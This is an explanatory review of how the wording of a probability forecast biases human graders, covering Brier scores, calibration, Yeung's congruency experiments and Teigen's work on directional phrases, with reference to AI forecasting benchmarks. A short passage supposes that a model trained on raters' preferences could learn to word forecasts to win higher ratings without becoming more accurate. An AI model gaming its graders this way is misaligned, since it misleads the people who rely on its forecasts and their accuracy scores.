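# How framing biases human judges grading AI predictions and risk estimates

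## What a forecast's grade should measure and how wording can enter it

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as an 80% chance of rain or a 5% chance that a company goes bankrupt within the year. Meteorologists, bookmakers and intelligence analysts have long made such forecasts. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make them too, on subjects from elections to car sales. Once the outcome is known, a computer can score the forecast with a formula, or a person, called a grader, can read it, compare it with what happened and rate it. Graders respond to a forecast's words as well as its number.

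Suppose teams A and B play a match that cannot end in a draw. One forecaster gives A an 80% chance of winning, and another gives A a 20% chance of losing. Losing is the complement (the opposite) of winning, and the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, so the two forecasts are equivalent. Both forecasters would accept the same bets at the same odds, and if A loses, both were equally far off.

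This equivalence holds only if two conditions are met. First, there must be exactly two possible results. If the match could end in a draw, a 20% chance of losing would not determine the chance of winning. Second, the reader must take the numbers as exact. If the reader takes them as "at least 20%" and "at least 80%", the forecasts differ, because the first puts A's chance of winning at 80% or lower and the second puts it at 80% or higher.

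### The Brier score

The most common formula for grading a forecast of this kind is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome: 1 if the event in the forecast happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Both wordings of the forecast about team A get the same score:

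| Forecast | Score if A loses | Score if A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance that A wins | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 20% chance that A loses | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The match holds for any p and o. Rewording a forecast in terms of the complement replaces p with 1 − p and o with 1 − o. The difference between them changes from p − o to o − p, which has the same square.

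A simpler grade that counted how often a forecaster leaned the right way would miss differences in the accuracy of their probabilities, as Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. If an event's true probability is 60%, and Alice forecasts 60% while Bob forecasts 100%, both are "right" 60% of the time. But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is lower, and therefore better, than Bob's 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

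The same example shows that a single grade is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Whenever the event happens, Bob scores a perfect 0 and Alice scores 0.16. Bob therefore beats Alice on six questions in ten, so someone who grades one forecast from each will more often than not prefer him. He still does much worse on average because his misses are penalized so heavily.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect such events not to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

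Even ten forecasts are fairly weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. If ten unrelated events each have a true probability of 70%, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. With a hundred such events, the count will usually be within about five of 70, and a grader can begin to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one.

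Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. Suppose home teams win half of their matches. A forecaster who says 50% before every match is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict who will win, and the Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster picks a favourite in each match and gives it a 90% chance, and the favourites win 80% of the time. She is overconfident by ten percentage points, but her average score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is much better.

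Yang and colleagues found a real case of this among LLMs. In their benchmark, Prophet Arena, models forecast events that people are betting on in prediction markets, and the market price serves as a rival forecast. To measure calibration, they sorted forecasts into bins by stated probability and compared each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. On 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, the model Llama-4-Scout had a worse Brier score than the market (0.219 against 0.187) but a smaller calibration error (0.060 against 0.069). Which of the two was the better forecaster depends on what the user needs. Someone deciding how much to stake on a forecast may care more about whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

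A grade for one forecast should measure how close the stated probability came to the outcome, and a grade for a long record can also measure calibration. Neither grade should depend on whether the forecaster worded the same prediction with "wins" or "loses".

### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by rewording something without changing its logical content. It violates what decision theorists call description invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same judgment or choice. In keeping with this principle, a forecast's Brier score is the same whether the forecaster states the probability of an event or of its complement. People often violate the principle, and graders tend to favour a forecast that names the outcome that happened, whatever probability it gave.

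*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration of framing, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% took the gamble.

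Part of the effect may come from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both possible results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, notes that the usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the options mention only the good side, only the bad side or both. A forecast such as "a 20% chance that A loses" has a similar gap, because the reader has to work out the other 80%.

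Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided framing effects into three kinds:

- Risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, presents a safe option and a gamble either as gains or as losses.
- Attribute framing describes a feature of a single thing favourably or unfavourably, and people then rate the thing.
- Goal framing tries to persuade people to do something, either by describing the benefits of doing it or by describing the costs of not doing it.

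Grading a forecast most resembles attribute framing, since the grader rates one thing rather than choosing between a safe option and a gamble. In a standard example from Flusberg and colleagues, people rate ground beef as less greasy and better tasting when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". Another of their examples is closer to forecasting because it rewords a probability. Participants in a 1996 study by Dunegan set a fine for a company that had run a deceptive advertisement. They set higher fines when they read of an 80% chance that the company knew the advertisement was deceptive than when they read of a 20% chance that it did not know.

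Dunegan's study differs from forecast grading in two ways. Participants judged the company, not the person who came up with the 80%, and one wording made the company look worse. In a match between two teams that the grader has no feelings about, neither "wins" nor "loses" is more flattering, but the words differ in whether they fit the result. These experiments make it plausible that rewording a probability can change a grade, but none of them had people grade a forecast against an outcome, and none involved AI forecasts.

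Researchers also disagree about whether framing effects are mistakes. Flusberg and colleagues side with those who think it is often rational to respond to wording, because a speaker's choice of words carries information. In one study they cite, people who read that girls do just as well as boys at math tended to conclude that boys have more natural talent for it, since the sentence treats boys as the standard. "Girls and boys do equally well at math" did not have this effect.

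The argument has some force for forecasts that people hear before the event. A colleague who mentions a 20% chance of losing instead of an 80% chance of winning may be hinting that the listener should prepare for a loss. The argument is much weaker for grading, because by then everyone knows the result and the grader has to judge how accurate the stated probability was. A hint might be a reason to call the forecaster helpful, but it doesn't make the 20% estimate more accurate.

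### Where formulas grade AI forecasts and where people do

Many AI forecasts are graded without relying on anyone's impression. In its *FutureEval* announcement, the forecasting website Metaculus describes a programme with a leaderboard of AI models, tournaments for forecasting bots and a comparison with human forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Metaculus told its own bots to reason in writing first and then give a probability. In Prophet Arena, each model also writes a short rationale, but Yang and colleagues score only the probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, the organisers choose the wording and the bot gives the chance of "yes", so a bot cannot improve its grade by describing the chance of "no" instead.

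Organisers also have to allow for how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so it makes sense to compare forecasters with one another. Metaculus therefore relies mainly on scores that compare forecasters on the same questions, and does not use the plain Brier score for its rankings.

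By that measure, the best bots are now very close to professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), since two equally good teams would nearly always finish at least that far apart by chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

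The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different benchmark and reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the question, disagrees. It has not found LLMs to be as good in its own client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that Metaculus's tournament questions are short-term by definition, which limits the conclusions they support.

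That objection applies to formulas in general. The Brier score needs an outcome, and a forecast about 2045 will not have one for many years. Until then, anyone judging the forecast has to rely on its argument, its wording and the forecaster's record on other questions.

Readers also form impressions of a forecast from its prose. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with forecasts by human experts. A formula can score the probabilities once the events are over, but readers can judge straight away whose reasoning they find convincing. Many chatbot forecasts contain no number. If a model answers that a bill "has a real chance of passing", somebody has to decide what probability the phrase means before a formula can score it.

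Risk estimates in reports on AI systems are often both vague and hard to check against outcomes. A developer may say there is a "low" chance that its model will help somebody carry out an attack. "Low" may not correspond to any particular probability, and the attack may never happen even if the risk was substantial. Regulators and the public must then judge the estimate mostly by reading it.

Human impressions can also affect how models learn to forecast. In a common training method, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the LLM to produce replies that the second model rates highly. When the request is for a forecast, the raters often have to choose before anybody knows the outcome. If they prefer one wording of an 80% forecast to another, training can push the model towards that wording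 without making its probabilities more accurate.

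## Forecasts worded like the outcome are rated more accurate

If team B beats team A, the forecasts "A has a 70% chance of winning" and "B has a 30% chance of winning" both have a Brier score of 0.49. Yet people tend to rate the second as more accurate, apparently because it names the winner. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, called this the congruency effect and tested it in seven experiments. These experiments are still the most direct evidence that wording affects how people grade a forecast against its outcome.

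Yeung divides a forecast into the event it names ("B will win") and the probability it gives that event (30%). A forecast is congruent if the event it names happens and incongruent if it doesn't, whatever the probability. If B wins, "a 1% chance that B wins" is congruent, even though it was a terrible forecast. The Brier score depends on both parts, and Yeung's experiments tested the hypothesis that people give the event too much weight and the probability too little.

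In a typical experiment, each subject read a short story containing a forecast, learned the result and graded the forecast. The stories used invented teams, parties and companies so subjects would have no reason to hope for either result. For six of the experiments, Yeung recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment began with an attention check, and Yeung excluded anyone who failed it from the analysis.

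### Asking whether a forecast was wrong, right or accurate

In Experiment 1A, 112 subjects read about a student who made a prediction before a college football game between universities A and B. Half read that the student gave B a 30% chance of winning, and half read that the student gave A a 70% chance. B won. Of those who read the congruent forecast ("B has a 30% chance"), 21.4% said it was wrong, compared with 51.8% of those who read the incongruent one. On a scale from 1 (extremely inaccurate) to 9 (extremely accurate), subjects gave the congruent forecast an average rating of 4.91 and the incongruent one 3.34.

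That gap is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much individual subjects differed. The ratio of the two, called Cohen's d, was 0.97, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect.

Grading by a cruder standard than the Brier score, such as whether the forecast favored the right outcome, would not explain the difference in ratings. Both wordings favored A, and B happened, so subjects using that standard alone would have marked both wrong. The effect is therefore distinct from laypeople's preference for forecasts that pick the winner, which Naborn (2024) studied.

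Repeating a team's name doesn't explain the difference either. Some participants read that "University A lost to University B" and others that "University B defeated University A", but ratings were about the same for both. A forecast was not rated higher when its grammatical subject was also the subject of the sentence about the result. Ratings depended on whether the event in the forecast was the event that happened.

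Experiment 1B repeated the study in Chinese at a university in Beijing, with a basketball game in place of the football game. Of the 137 students, 62 failed the attention check, leaving 75. Students again rated the congruent forecast as more accurate (5.55 against 4.00, d = 1.02). Fewer students called the congruent forecast wrong (16% against 32%), but with so few students this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

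In both of these experiments, subjects had to say whether the forecast was wrong before they rated its accuracy, and the negative question might have influenced the ratings. Experiment 2 used the football story with 78 new subjects and asked instead whether the forecast was right. 55.0% said yes for the congruent wording and 21.1% for the incongruent wording. The accuracy ratings were 5.05 for the congruent wording and 3.39 for the incongruent wording (d = 0.88).

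A comparison of Experiments 1A and 2 shows that people are more willing to say a forecast "wasn't wrong" than to say it was "right". For the congruent forecast, 78.6% said it wasn't wrong and 55.0% said it was right. For the incongruent forecast, 48.2% said it wasn't wrong and 21.1% said it was right. The gap between the congruent and incongruent forecasts was similar for both questions, at 30 percentage points when subjects judged whether the forecast was wrong and 34 when they judged whether it was right.

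An earlier pilot study gave a less clear result. Yeung (2013), in *Framing effects in evaluation of accuracy of others' predictions*, asked 82 people about a forecast of the 2012 US presidential election a few weeks after Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney. The forecast gave either Romney a 20% chance or Obama an 80% chance, and the subjects were asked whether it would have been wrong if Romney had won. The shares who said yes (40% and 52%) did not differ significantly. The Romney wording got higher accuracy ratings (4.58 against 3.17), but the accuracy question did not repeat "if Romney had won", so some subjects may have been grading the forecast against Obama's actual victory. The later experiments avoid this problem by using invented stories.

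### Four wordings of one election forecast

The football experiments always contrasted one team's chance of winning with the other's. A two-party contest also allows forecasts about losing, and Experiment 3 used all four possible wordings. Its 133 subjects read that a polling company had made a forecast about an election that only the NRT party or the CTS party could win. The CTS party won. Each subject saw one of these forecasts, all with a Brier score of 0.64:

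- The CTS party had a 20% chance of winning (congruent).
- The NRT party had a 20% chance of losing (congruent).
- The CTS party had an 80% chance of losing (incongruent).
- The NRT party had an 80% chance of winning (incongruent).

On the nine-point scale, the two congruent wordings averaged 4.32 and the two incongruent wordings averaged 2.42 (d = 0.96). Neither the party named nor the choice between "winning" and "losing" explained the difference. The closest congruent and incongruent wordings were "CTS 20% winning" (3.72) and "NRT 80% winning" (2.72), and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Subjects in this experiment rated only accuracy, so the earlier results did not depend on first asking people whether the forecast was right or wrong.

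Another possible explanation was that subjects judged bold predictions harshly when they failed. In every experiment up to this point, the congruent forecast had contained a low number (20% or 30%) and the incongruent forecast a high one (70% or 80%).

### When accuracy and wording pull in opposite directions

Experiment 4 separated the two explanations. Its 124 subjects read a student's forecast about a proposition on bus passes in a student council election. One group read "70% chance that the proposition will pass", and the other read "30% chance that the proposition will fail". Half of each group learned that the proposition had passed, and half learned that it had failed. The subjects rated the forecast's accuracy from 1 to 7.

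| Forecast | Result | Congruent? | Brier score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pass | Passed | Yes | 0.09 | 5.97 |
| 30% fail | Passed | No | 0.09 | 3.79 |
| 70% pass | Failed | No | 0.49 | 2.64 |
| 30% fail | Failed | Yes | 0.49 | 3.74 |

When the proposition passed, the congruent forecast had the high number and was still rated more than two points better. So the effect cannot just be a penalty for bold predictions.

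Subjects gave the "30% fail" forecast practically the same rating whether the proposition passed or failed, even though its Brier score was much better if the proposition passed (0.09) than if it failed (0.49). This happened because two influences on the rating almost cancelled out. The better Brier score raised the rating by 1.69 points, averaged over the two wordings, and naming the event that happened raised it by 1.64 points, averaged over the two results. When the proposition failed, "70% pass" had the worse Brier score and also named the event that didn't happen, so its rating was 3.33 points lower (1.69 + 1.64) than when the proposition passed. "30% fail" also had the worse Brier score when the proposition failed, but it named the event that happened, so its rating was only 0.05 points lower (1.69 − 1.64).

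These subjects therefore cared about accuracy, but the wording mattered to them about as much as the difference between a good forecast and a poor one. The pattern was the same when they next rated the same forecast as if the result had gone the other way. "70% pass" got 5.49 for a pass and 2.74 for a failure, while "30% fail" got 4.00 and 4.07, slightly higher for the result that made it less accurate.

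A forecaster could exploit this effect by always naming the likelier event. Suppose she gives many propositions a 70% chance of passing, and 70% of them pass. If graders gave every forecast the ratings in the table, the wording "70% pass" would average 0.7 × 5.97 + 0.3 × 2.64, or about 5.0, and "30% fail" would average 0.7 × 3.79 + 0.3 × 3.74, or about 3.8. Choosing the first wording would raise her rating by more than a point on a seven-point scale without making her forecasts more accurate. Yeung found no significant overall difference between the two wordings (4.2 against 3.9), but that comparison gave passes and failures about equal weight. In a real record, the events a good forecaster considers likely happen more often than not, so naming them would raise her average rating.

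If raters already knew the results, an AI model trained on their ratings could pick up the same habit, and its higher ratings would look like better forecasting.

### Choosing between two forecasters

Graders who see only one wording may not realise that there is another. In Experiment 5, subjects saw both, and the incongruent forecast was slightly better. They imagined managing two analysts at an investment firm who had made predictions about a company called Acme. Analyst A had given an 80% chance that Acme would go public, and analyst B had given a 15% chance that it would not. Acme did not go public. A's forecast implied a 20% chance of this result, compared with B's 15%, so A's Brier score was 0.64 and B's was 0.7225. Each analyst had also made two other predictions without probabilities, and one of each analyst's two came true.

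Of the 85 subjects, 56 (65.9%) said the analyst with the congruent but worse forecast had made the better predictions. Someone who ignored the percentages might have reached this answer by counting, because analyst B seems to have got two predictions out of three right and analyst A only one.

Subjects' preferences depended heavily on which forecast they read first. When they read the congruent forecast first, 35 out of 44 preferred it. When they read the incongruent forecast first, 21 preferred the congruent forecast and 20 preferred the incongruent one. A preference for whichever forecast came first cannot alone explain these results, because it would have given the incongruent forecast a clear majority in the second group. Still, anyone comparing forecasts side by side should vary which one comes first.

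Yeung also tested whether subjects chose the congruent forecast because the other analyst's 80% struck them as overconfident. If so, subjects who preferred the congruent analyst should have been especially likely to see the incongruent analyst as more confident. But only 57% of them did, compared with 62% of those who preferred the incongruent analyst. This result doesn't support the overconfidence explanation, though a test with 85 subjects could have missed a weak relationship.

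Numerate people seem less susceptible to the effect. The subjects took an eight-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers such as percentages. Those who chose the worse forecast answered 4.43 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.41 for those who chose the better one. Nobody scored eight, and 14 of the 32 subjects who scored six or seven still chose the worse forecast, so selecting graders for numeracy would be only a partial remedy.

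### Telling graders that the wordings are equivalent

The simplest remedy would be to show graders both wordings and point out that they mean the same thing. Experiment 6 tested this with 115 subjects. They read that a friend had given either the NRT party a 20% chance of winning an election or the CTS party an 80% chance. No other party could win, and the NRT party won. On a seven-point scale, subjects rated the congruent wording (NRT, 20%) 3.29 on average and the incongruent wording (CTS, 80%) 2.07 (d = 0.81).

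The next page showed each subject the other wording and explained that it was another way of stating Chris's prediction. Yeung then asked whether the two wordings were logically the same, and 74% of subjects chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Subjects then re-rated the forecast they had read first and could change their answer. The averages moved closer together, to 3.00 for the congruent wording and 2.30 for the incongruent one. The effect shrank from d = 0.81 to 0.53, and the difference in points fell by a little over 40%.

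It is less clear why so much of the effect remained. Most subjects (58%) gave the same rating both times. Some may still have considered the congruent forecast more accurate, but others may just have wanted to be consistent with their first answer. A grader who sees both wordings before giving any rating might do better, but Experiment 6 did not test that.

The wordings would not be equivalent if people read "20%" as "at least 20%", but the experiment provides some evidence against that reading. Subjects explained in their own words why they considered the wordings the same or different. Of the sixteen who were neutral or disagreed that the wordings were the same, none mentioned upper or lower bounds, and five brought up the minor parties, although the story had ruled those out. People may still read a number as "at least" that number without being able to explain it.

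Subjects also underestimated how much wording affected them, or overestimated how much it affects other people. On a seven-point scale, they rated its effect on their own evaluations at 2.55 and the effect it might have on a friend's at 3.30. Asking graders whether the phrasing influenced them is therefore a poor way to check for the effect.

### Why the match matters so much

Yeung based the hypothesis on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed to explain framing effects like the one in the disease problem. According to the theory, people prefer to reason with the gist of a number instead of its exact value, and they use the crudest gist that is enough for the task. For quantities, the crudest categories are none, some and all.

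The 2014 Super Bowl, which the Denver Broncos lost, shows how this would work for a forecast. A reader would simplify "an 80% chance that Denver will win" to "some chance that Denver will win", and "a 20% chance that Denver will lose" to "some chance that Denver will lose". Without the percentages, only the second gist fits the result.

Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, found similarly coarse grading of forecasts that give a range, such as the expected size of a flood or volcanic eruption. People seemed to sort these forecasts into hits and misses. They considered a forecast accurate if the observed size fell inside the range or on its edge, and paid little attention to how far it was from the value given as most likely.

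But gist cannot be the whole explanation. If graders took only "some chance" from a forecast, they would give congruent 70% and 30% forecasts the same rating. In Experiment 4, they rated the 70% forecast 5.97 and the 30% forecast 3.74. Yeung acknowledges that people probably use the percentage in some way the hypothesis does not describe.

On the compatibility account, graders consider the percentage but give it too little weight because they have no obvious way to compare it with the result. "B won" is easy to compare with "B will win" and harder to compare with "30%". In other kinds of judgment, people give extra weight to information that is easy to match with the answer they have to give. The compatibility account fits Experiment 4 better than the pure gist account does, but none of the experiments tested the two against each other.

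The effect may arise partly because incongruent forecasts are harder to grade. If B wins, a higher probability for "B wins" means a better forecast, but graders have to reverse the scale for "A wins". Yeung tested this in an experiment reported in a later conference poster with the same title as the 2014 paper. The NRT party won the election in every version of the story, and the forecast gave it a chance of "winning" or "losing" that ranged from 2% to 98% in nine steps. Ratings of the "losing" forecasts should have fallen steadily as the percentage rose, but they did not. Yeung calls this initial evidence that the effect comes from poor grading of incongruent forecasts.

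Similarly, in Experiment 4, an improvement in the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.09 raised ratings of congruent forecasts by 2.23 points (from 3.74 to 5.97), but ratings of incongruent forecasts by only 1.15 points (from 2.64 to 3.79).

People also fail to reverse a forecast when they would benefit from doing so. In *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?* (Naborn and Perfecto, 2022), participants could see a prediction from either a model that was right 50% of the time or one that was right 30% of the time. With only two possible results, the 30% model is more useful, because anyone who predicts the opposite will be right 70% of the time. Yet 77.7% of the 278 participants, who had an incentive to choose well, chose the 50% model.

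Still, difficulty with the complement can explain only part of the congruency effect. In Experiment 6, subjects read the complement on the page instead of having to work it out, and a sizeable difference remained.

### How far the results extend, and to AI forecasts in particular

Yeung analysed 722 sets of answers across the seven experiments, and forecasts with the congruent wording were rated more accurate in all seven. The effects were large and appeared in two countries and with several kinds of story, so the basic result is unlikely to be a fluke. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that research on framing effects in general still looks solid, while many findings about priming (subtle cues that supposedly influence behaviour) have failed to replicate.

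No other research group appears to have published a direct replication of the seven experiments. The most similar study is Jenkins (2018), in which 436 participants rated a forecast as more correct when its probability words pointed towards what happened. The good record of framing effects in general is weaker support than a replication of this particular effect would be.

The experiments also differ from professional grading in several ways. The subjects were students and members of the public, and there seems to be no version with experienced forecasters or forecast evaluators. They graded imaginary forecasts with nothing at stake, and earlier research cited by Yeung suggests framing has less influence on important personal decisions. Nobody told them what "accurate" meant or gave them a scoring formula. They graded a single forecast or chose between two analysts, so they had no long record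 to check for calibration. Any of these differences could make the effect smaller in practice, but the experiments don't show by how much.

Yeung does not accept the defence that a forecaster's choice of words carries information, at least when the task is to evaluate a prediction.

No published experiment appears to have tested the congruency effect with a forecast that subjects believed came from an AI. The closest is a hiring study by Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, in which 750 people recruited online acted as recruiters. They saw each candidate's grades, work experience and a forecast from an AI tool, then decided whether to offer an interview. The forecast gave the probability of success (such as 80%), the equivalent probability of failure (20%) or both in a table. The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI, either in the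 full sample (p = 0.31) or among those who passed the attention checks.

This null result is weak evidence about grading. The study measured whether people followed the forecast. They never graded it against an outcome, so they had no match or mismatch in wording to notice. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other details about each candidate may have distracted people from the wording. The measure of agreement could also have hidden an effect. It counted people as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or rejected one with a lower chance. If the word "success" made people more willing to invite everybody, agreement would have risen for strong candidates and fallen for weak ones, partly cancelling out.

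*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests whether LLMs change their advice when given equivalent statements, such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding. It therefore examines how framing affects models, rather than how it affects people grading a model's forecasts.

Indirect evidence suggests that the congruency effect extends to AI forecasts. The effect appeared whether the forecaster was a fellow student, a polling company, an investment analyst or a friend, and the proposed explanations depend on how graders compare a forecast's wording with the result, regardless of who made the forecast. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Graders might take an AI's percentage more seriously than a student's, which would reduce the influence of the wording, or they might be quicker to dismiss an AI that seems to have named the wrong winner. Repeating the football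 study and telling half of the subjects that the forecast came from a chatbot could test this.

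## Probability words that point toward or away from an event

The forecasts in Yeung's experiments gave percentages and differed in which event they named, but many forecasts have no percentage. A person or chatbot may say that a bill has "a chance" of passing, or that it is "not certain" to pass. Both answers name the same event, but the first draws attention to the bill passing and the second to it failing. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality. "A chance", "possible" and "likely" are positive because they point towards the event happening, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "not certain" are negative.

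A positive phrase can convey a low probability, as "a small chance" does, and a negative phrase can convey a high one, as "not entirely certain" does. Direction also doesn't depend on whether the event is welcome, so "a high risk of death" is positive.

### Two oil-price forecasters

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen introduced the idea in the late 1980s with a small study of two imaginary economists, which he described in a talk about his career (Teigen, 2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*). Forecaster A said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October. Forecaster B said it was "not quite certain" that it would.

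Teigen asked one group which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, and two thirds chose B. They took "not quite certain" to mean more than 50% but less than 100%, perhaps 70%. He told a second group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two thirds chose A.

Suppose A's "possible" means 40% and B's "not quite certain" means 70%. When the price reaches $20, A's Brier score is 0.36 and B's is 0.09, so B was much closer. Yet most of the second group preferred A, whom Teigen describes as being on the right track.

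The study put the two questions to different groups, so it doesn't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But if a single group had answered both questions and split the same way, at least a third of its members would have said that A was more right even though they thought B had given the higher probability.

### Testing which way a phrase points

In the 1990s, Teigen and his colleague Brun devised a simple test of a phrase's direction. They asked people to complete sentences such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because …". After "possible", people gave reasons why prices would rise, such as greater demand. After "not quite certain", they gave reasons why prices would not rise, such as new oil fields. A phrase is positive if people complete it with reasons for the event and negative if they give reasons against it.

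People agree far more about whether a probability phrase points toward or away from an event than about what probability it means. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews studies in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese, and reports that most of the phrases studied point clearly one way. He also notes that people have translated "not certain" into numbers ranging from 5% to 70%. A grader may therefore be sure which way a forecast pointed but have little idea what probability the forecaster meant.

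The exceptions are mostly phrases for low probabilities. People can give reasons both for and against an event described as having "a small probability", since the phrase still means the event could happen. Percentages are also more ambiguous than words. When people completed sentences about a team's percentage chance of success, they usually explained why the team might succeed, especially when the number was high. Even at 30%, they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons for failure. So readers may disagree about whether "a 30% chance" is encouraging, but nearly all of them find "unlikely" discouraging.

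The direction of a probability phrase affects the advice people give. In a 1999 study by Teigen and Brun, participants read about Marianne, who was considering a controversial new treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said they would advise her to try it. Only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help said the same, although the researchers took both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

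### When something "unlikely" happens

If people hear "unlikely" as a statement that something won't happen, they should judge the forecaster harshly when it does. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested this in three experiments in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. In the first, 291 people read about a volcanic eruption. A volcanologist described lava travelling 3.5 km as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or with both expressions, in either order. The lava then travelled that far. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning this, and afterwards also rated how correct the prediction had been.

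The expert lost credibility in every version, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood". Correctness ratings showed the same pattern. Adding the number in brackets after the word helped little, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" still did significantly worse than the number alone on both measures. Putting the number first helped more, and participants considered "20% likelihood (unlikely)" significantly more correct than "unlikely".

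The second experiment suggests that numbers don't get their advantage over words by being precise and so making an expert seem competent. Its 243 participants read about a flood or a forest fire, and the vague "10–30% likelihood" did as well as "20% likelihood". Both did better than "unlikely". In the third experiment, with 246 participants, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference either.

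The wording changed how people graded the expert after the outcome, but across the three experiments it had no consistent effect on the expert's credibility before the outcome was known. It also made no difference to whether participants said they would evacuate a city when the volcanologist repeated the forecast two years later.

All of these forecasts "failed", meaning that the less probable result happened. The experiments could not show whether numbers always protect a forecaster's reputation or whether "unlikely" did worse just because it pointed away from the event that happened. An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, had partly addressed this question by finding that numbers did better than words after a failed forecast only when the stated probability was low.

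### Comparing "unlikely" with a low number

Collins and Mandel (2019) added the missing cases, in which the forecast succeeds. Participants imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that a substantial rise over the next year was "unlikely" or "likely", or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of happening. In the story, the participant bought the stock if the probability was high and stayed away if it was low. The stock then rose or fell substantially.

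Each participant saw one of the eight combinations of format, probability and outcome, then rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel averaged these answers into a credibility score. The first experiment had 258 participants. The second had 601 and changed the numbers to 25% and 75%.

If people simply prefer numbers, numbers should win throughout. If direction is what counts, "unlikely" should lose more credibility than a low number when the stock rises and gain more when it falls. At high probabilities the format should not matter, because "likely" and "a 75% chance" both point towards a rise. Both experiments supported the second explanation:

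| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | More credible format | Effect size (d), first experiment | Effect size (d), second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Rose | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low probability | Fell | "Unlikely" | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High probability | Rose | No significant difference | – | – |
| High probability | Fell | No significant difference | – | – |

In the first experiment, whether the forecast succeeded strongly affected the adviser's credibility, except when the adviser had given a low number. Yeung's "30% chance that the proposition will fail" also earned nearly identical ratings whether the proposition passed or failed. A forecast with a low number names one event but implies that the other will probably happen, so it partly fits either result. The word "unlikely" commits the forecaster more clearly to one result.

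The experiments used only one story and two probability words, so they don't show how large the effect is for other phrases. The numerical forecasts also contained the word "chance", which a reviewer suspected of being positive in itself. Collins and Mandel think "chance" is neutral and propose testing phrases such as "an unlikely chance". If the reviewer is right, some of the protection that low numbers seemed to offer came from the word "chance".

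### Numerical error and implied advice

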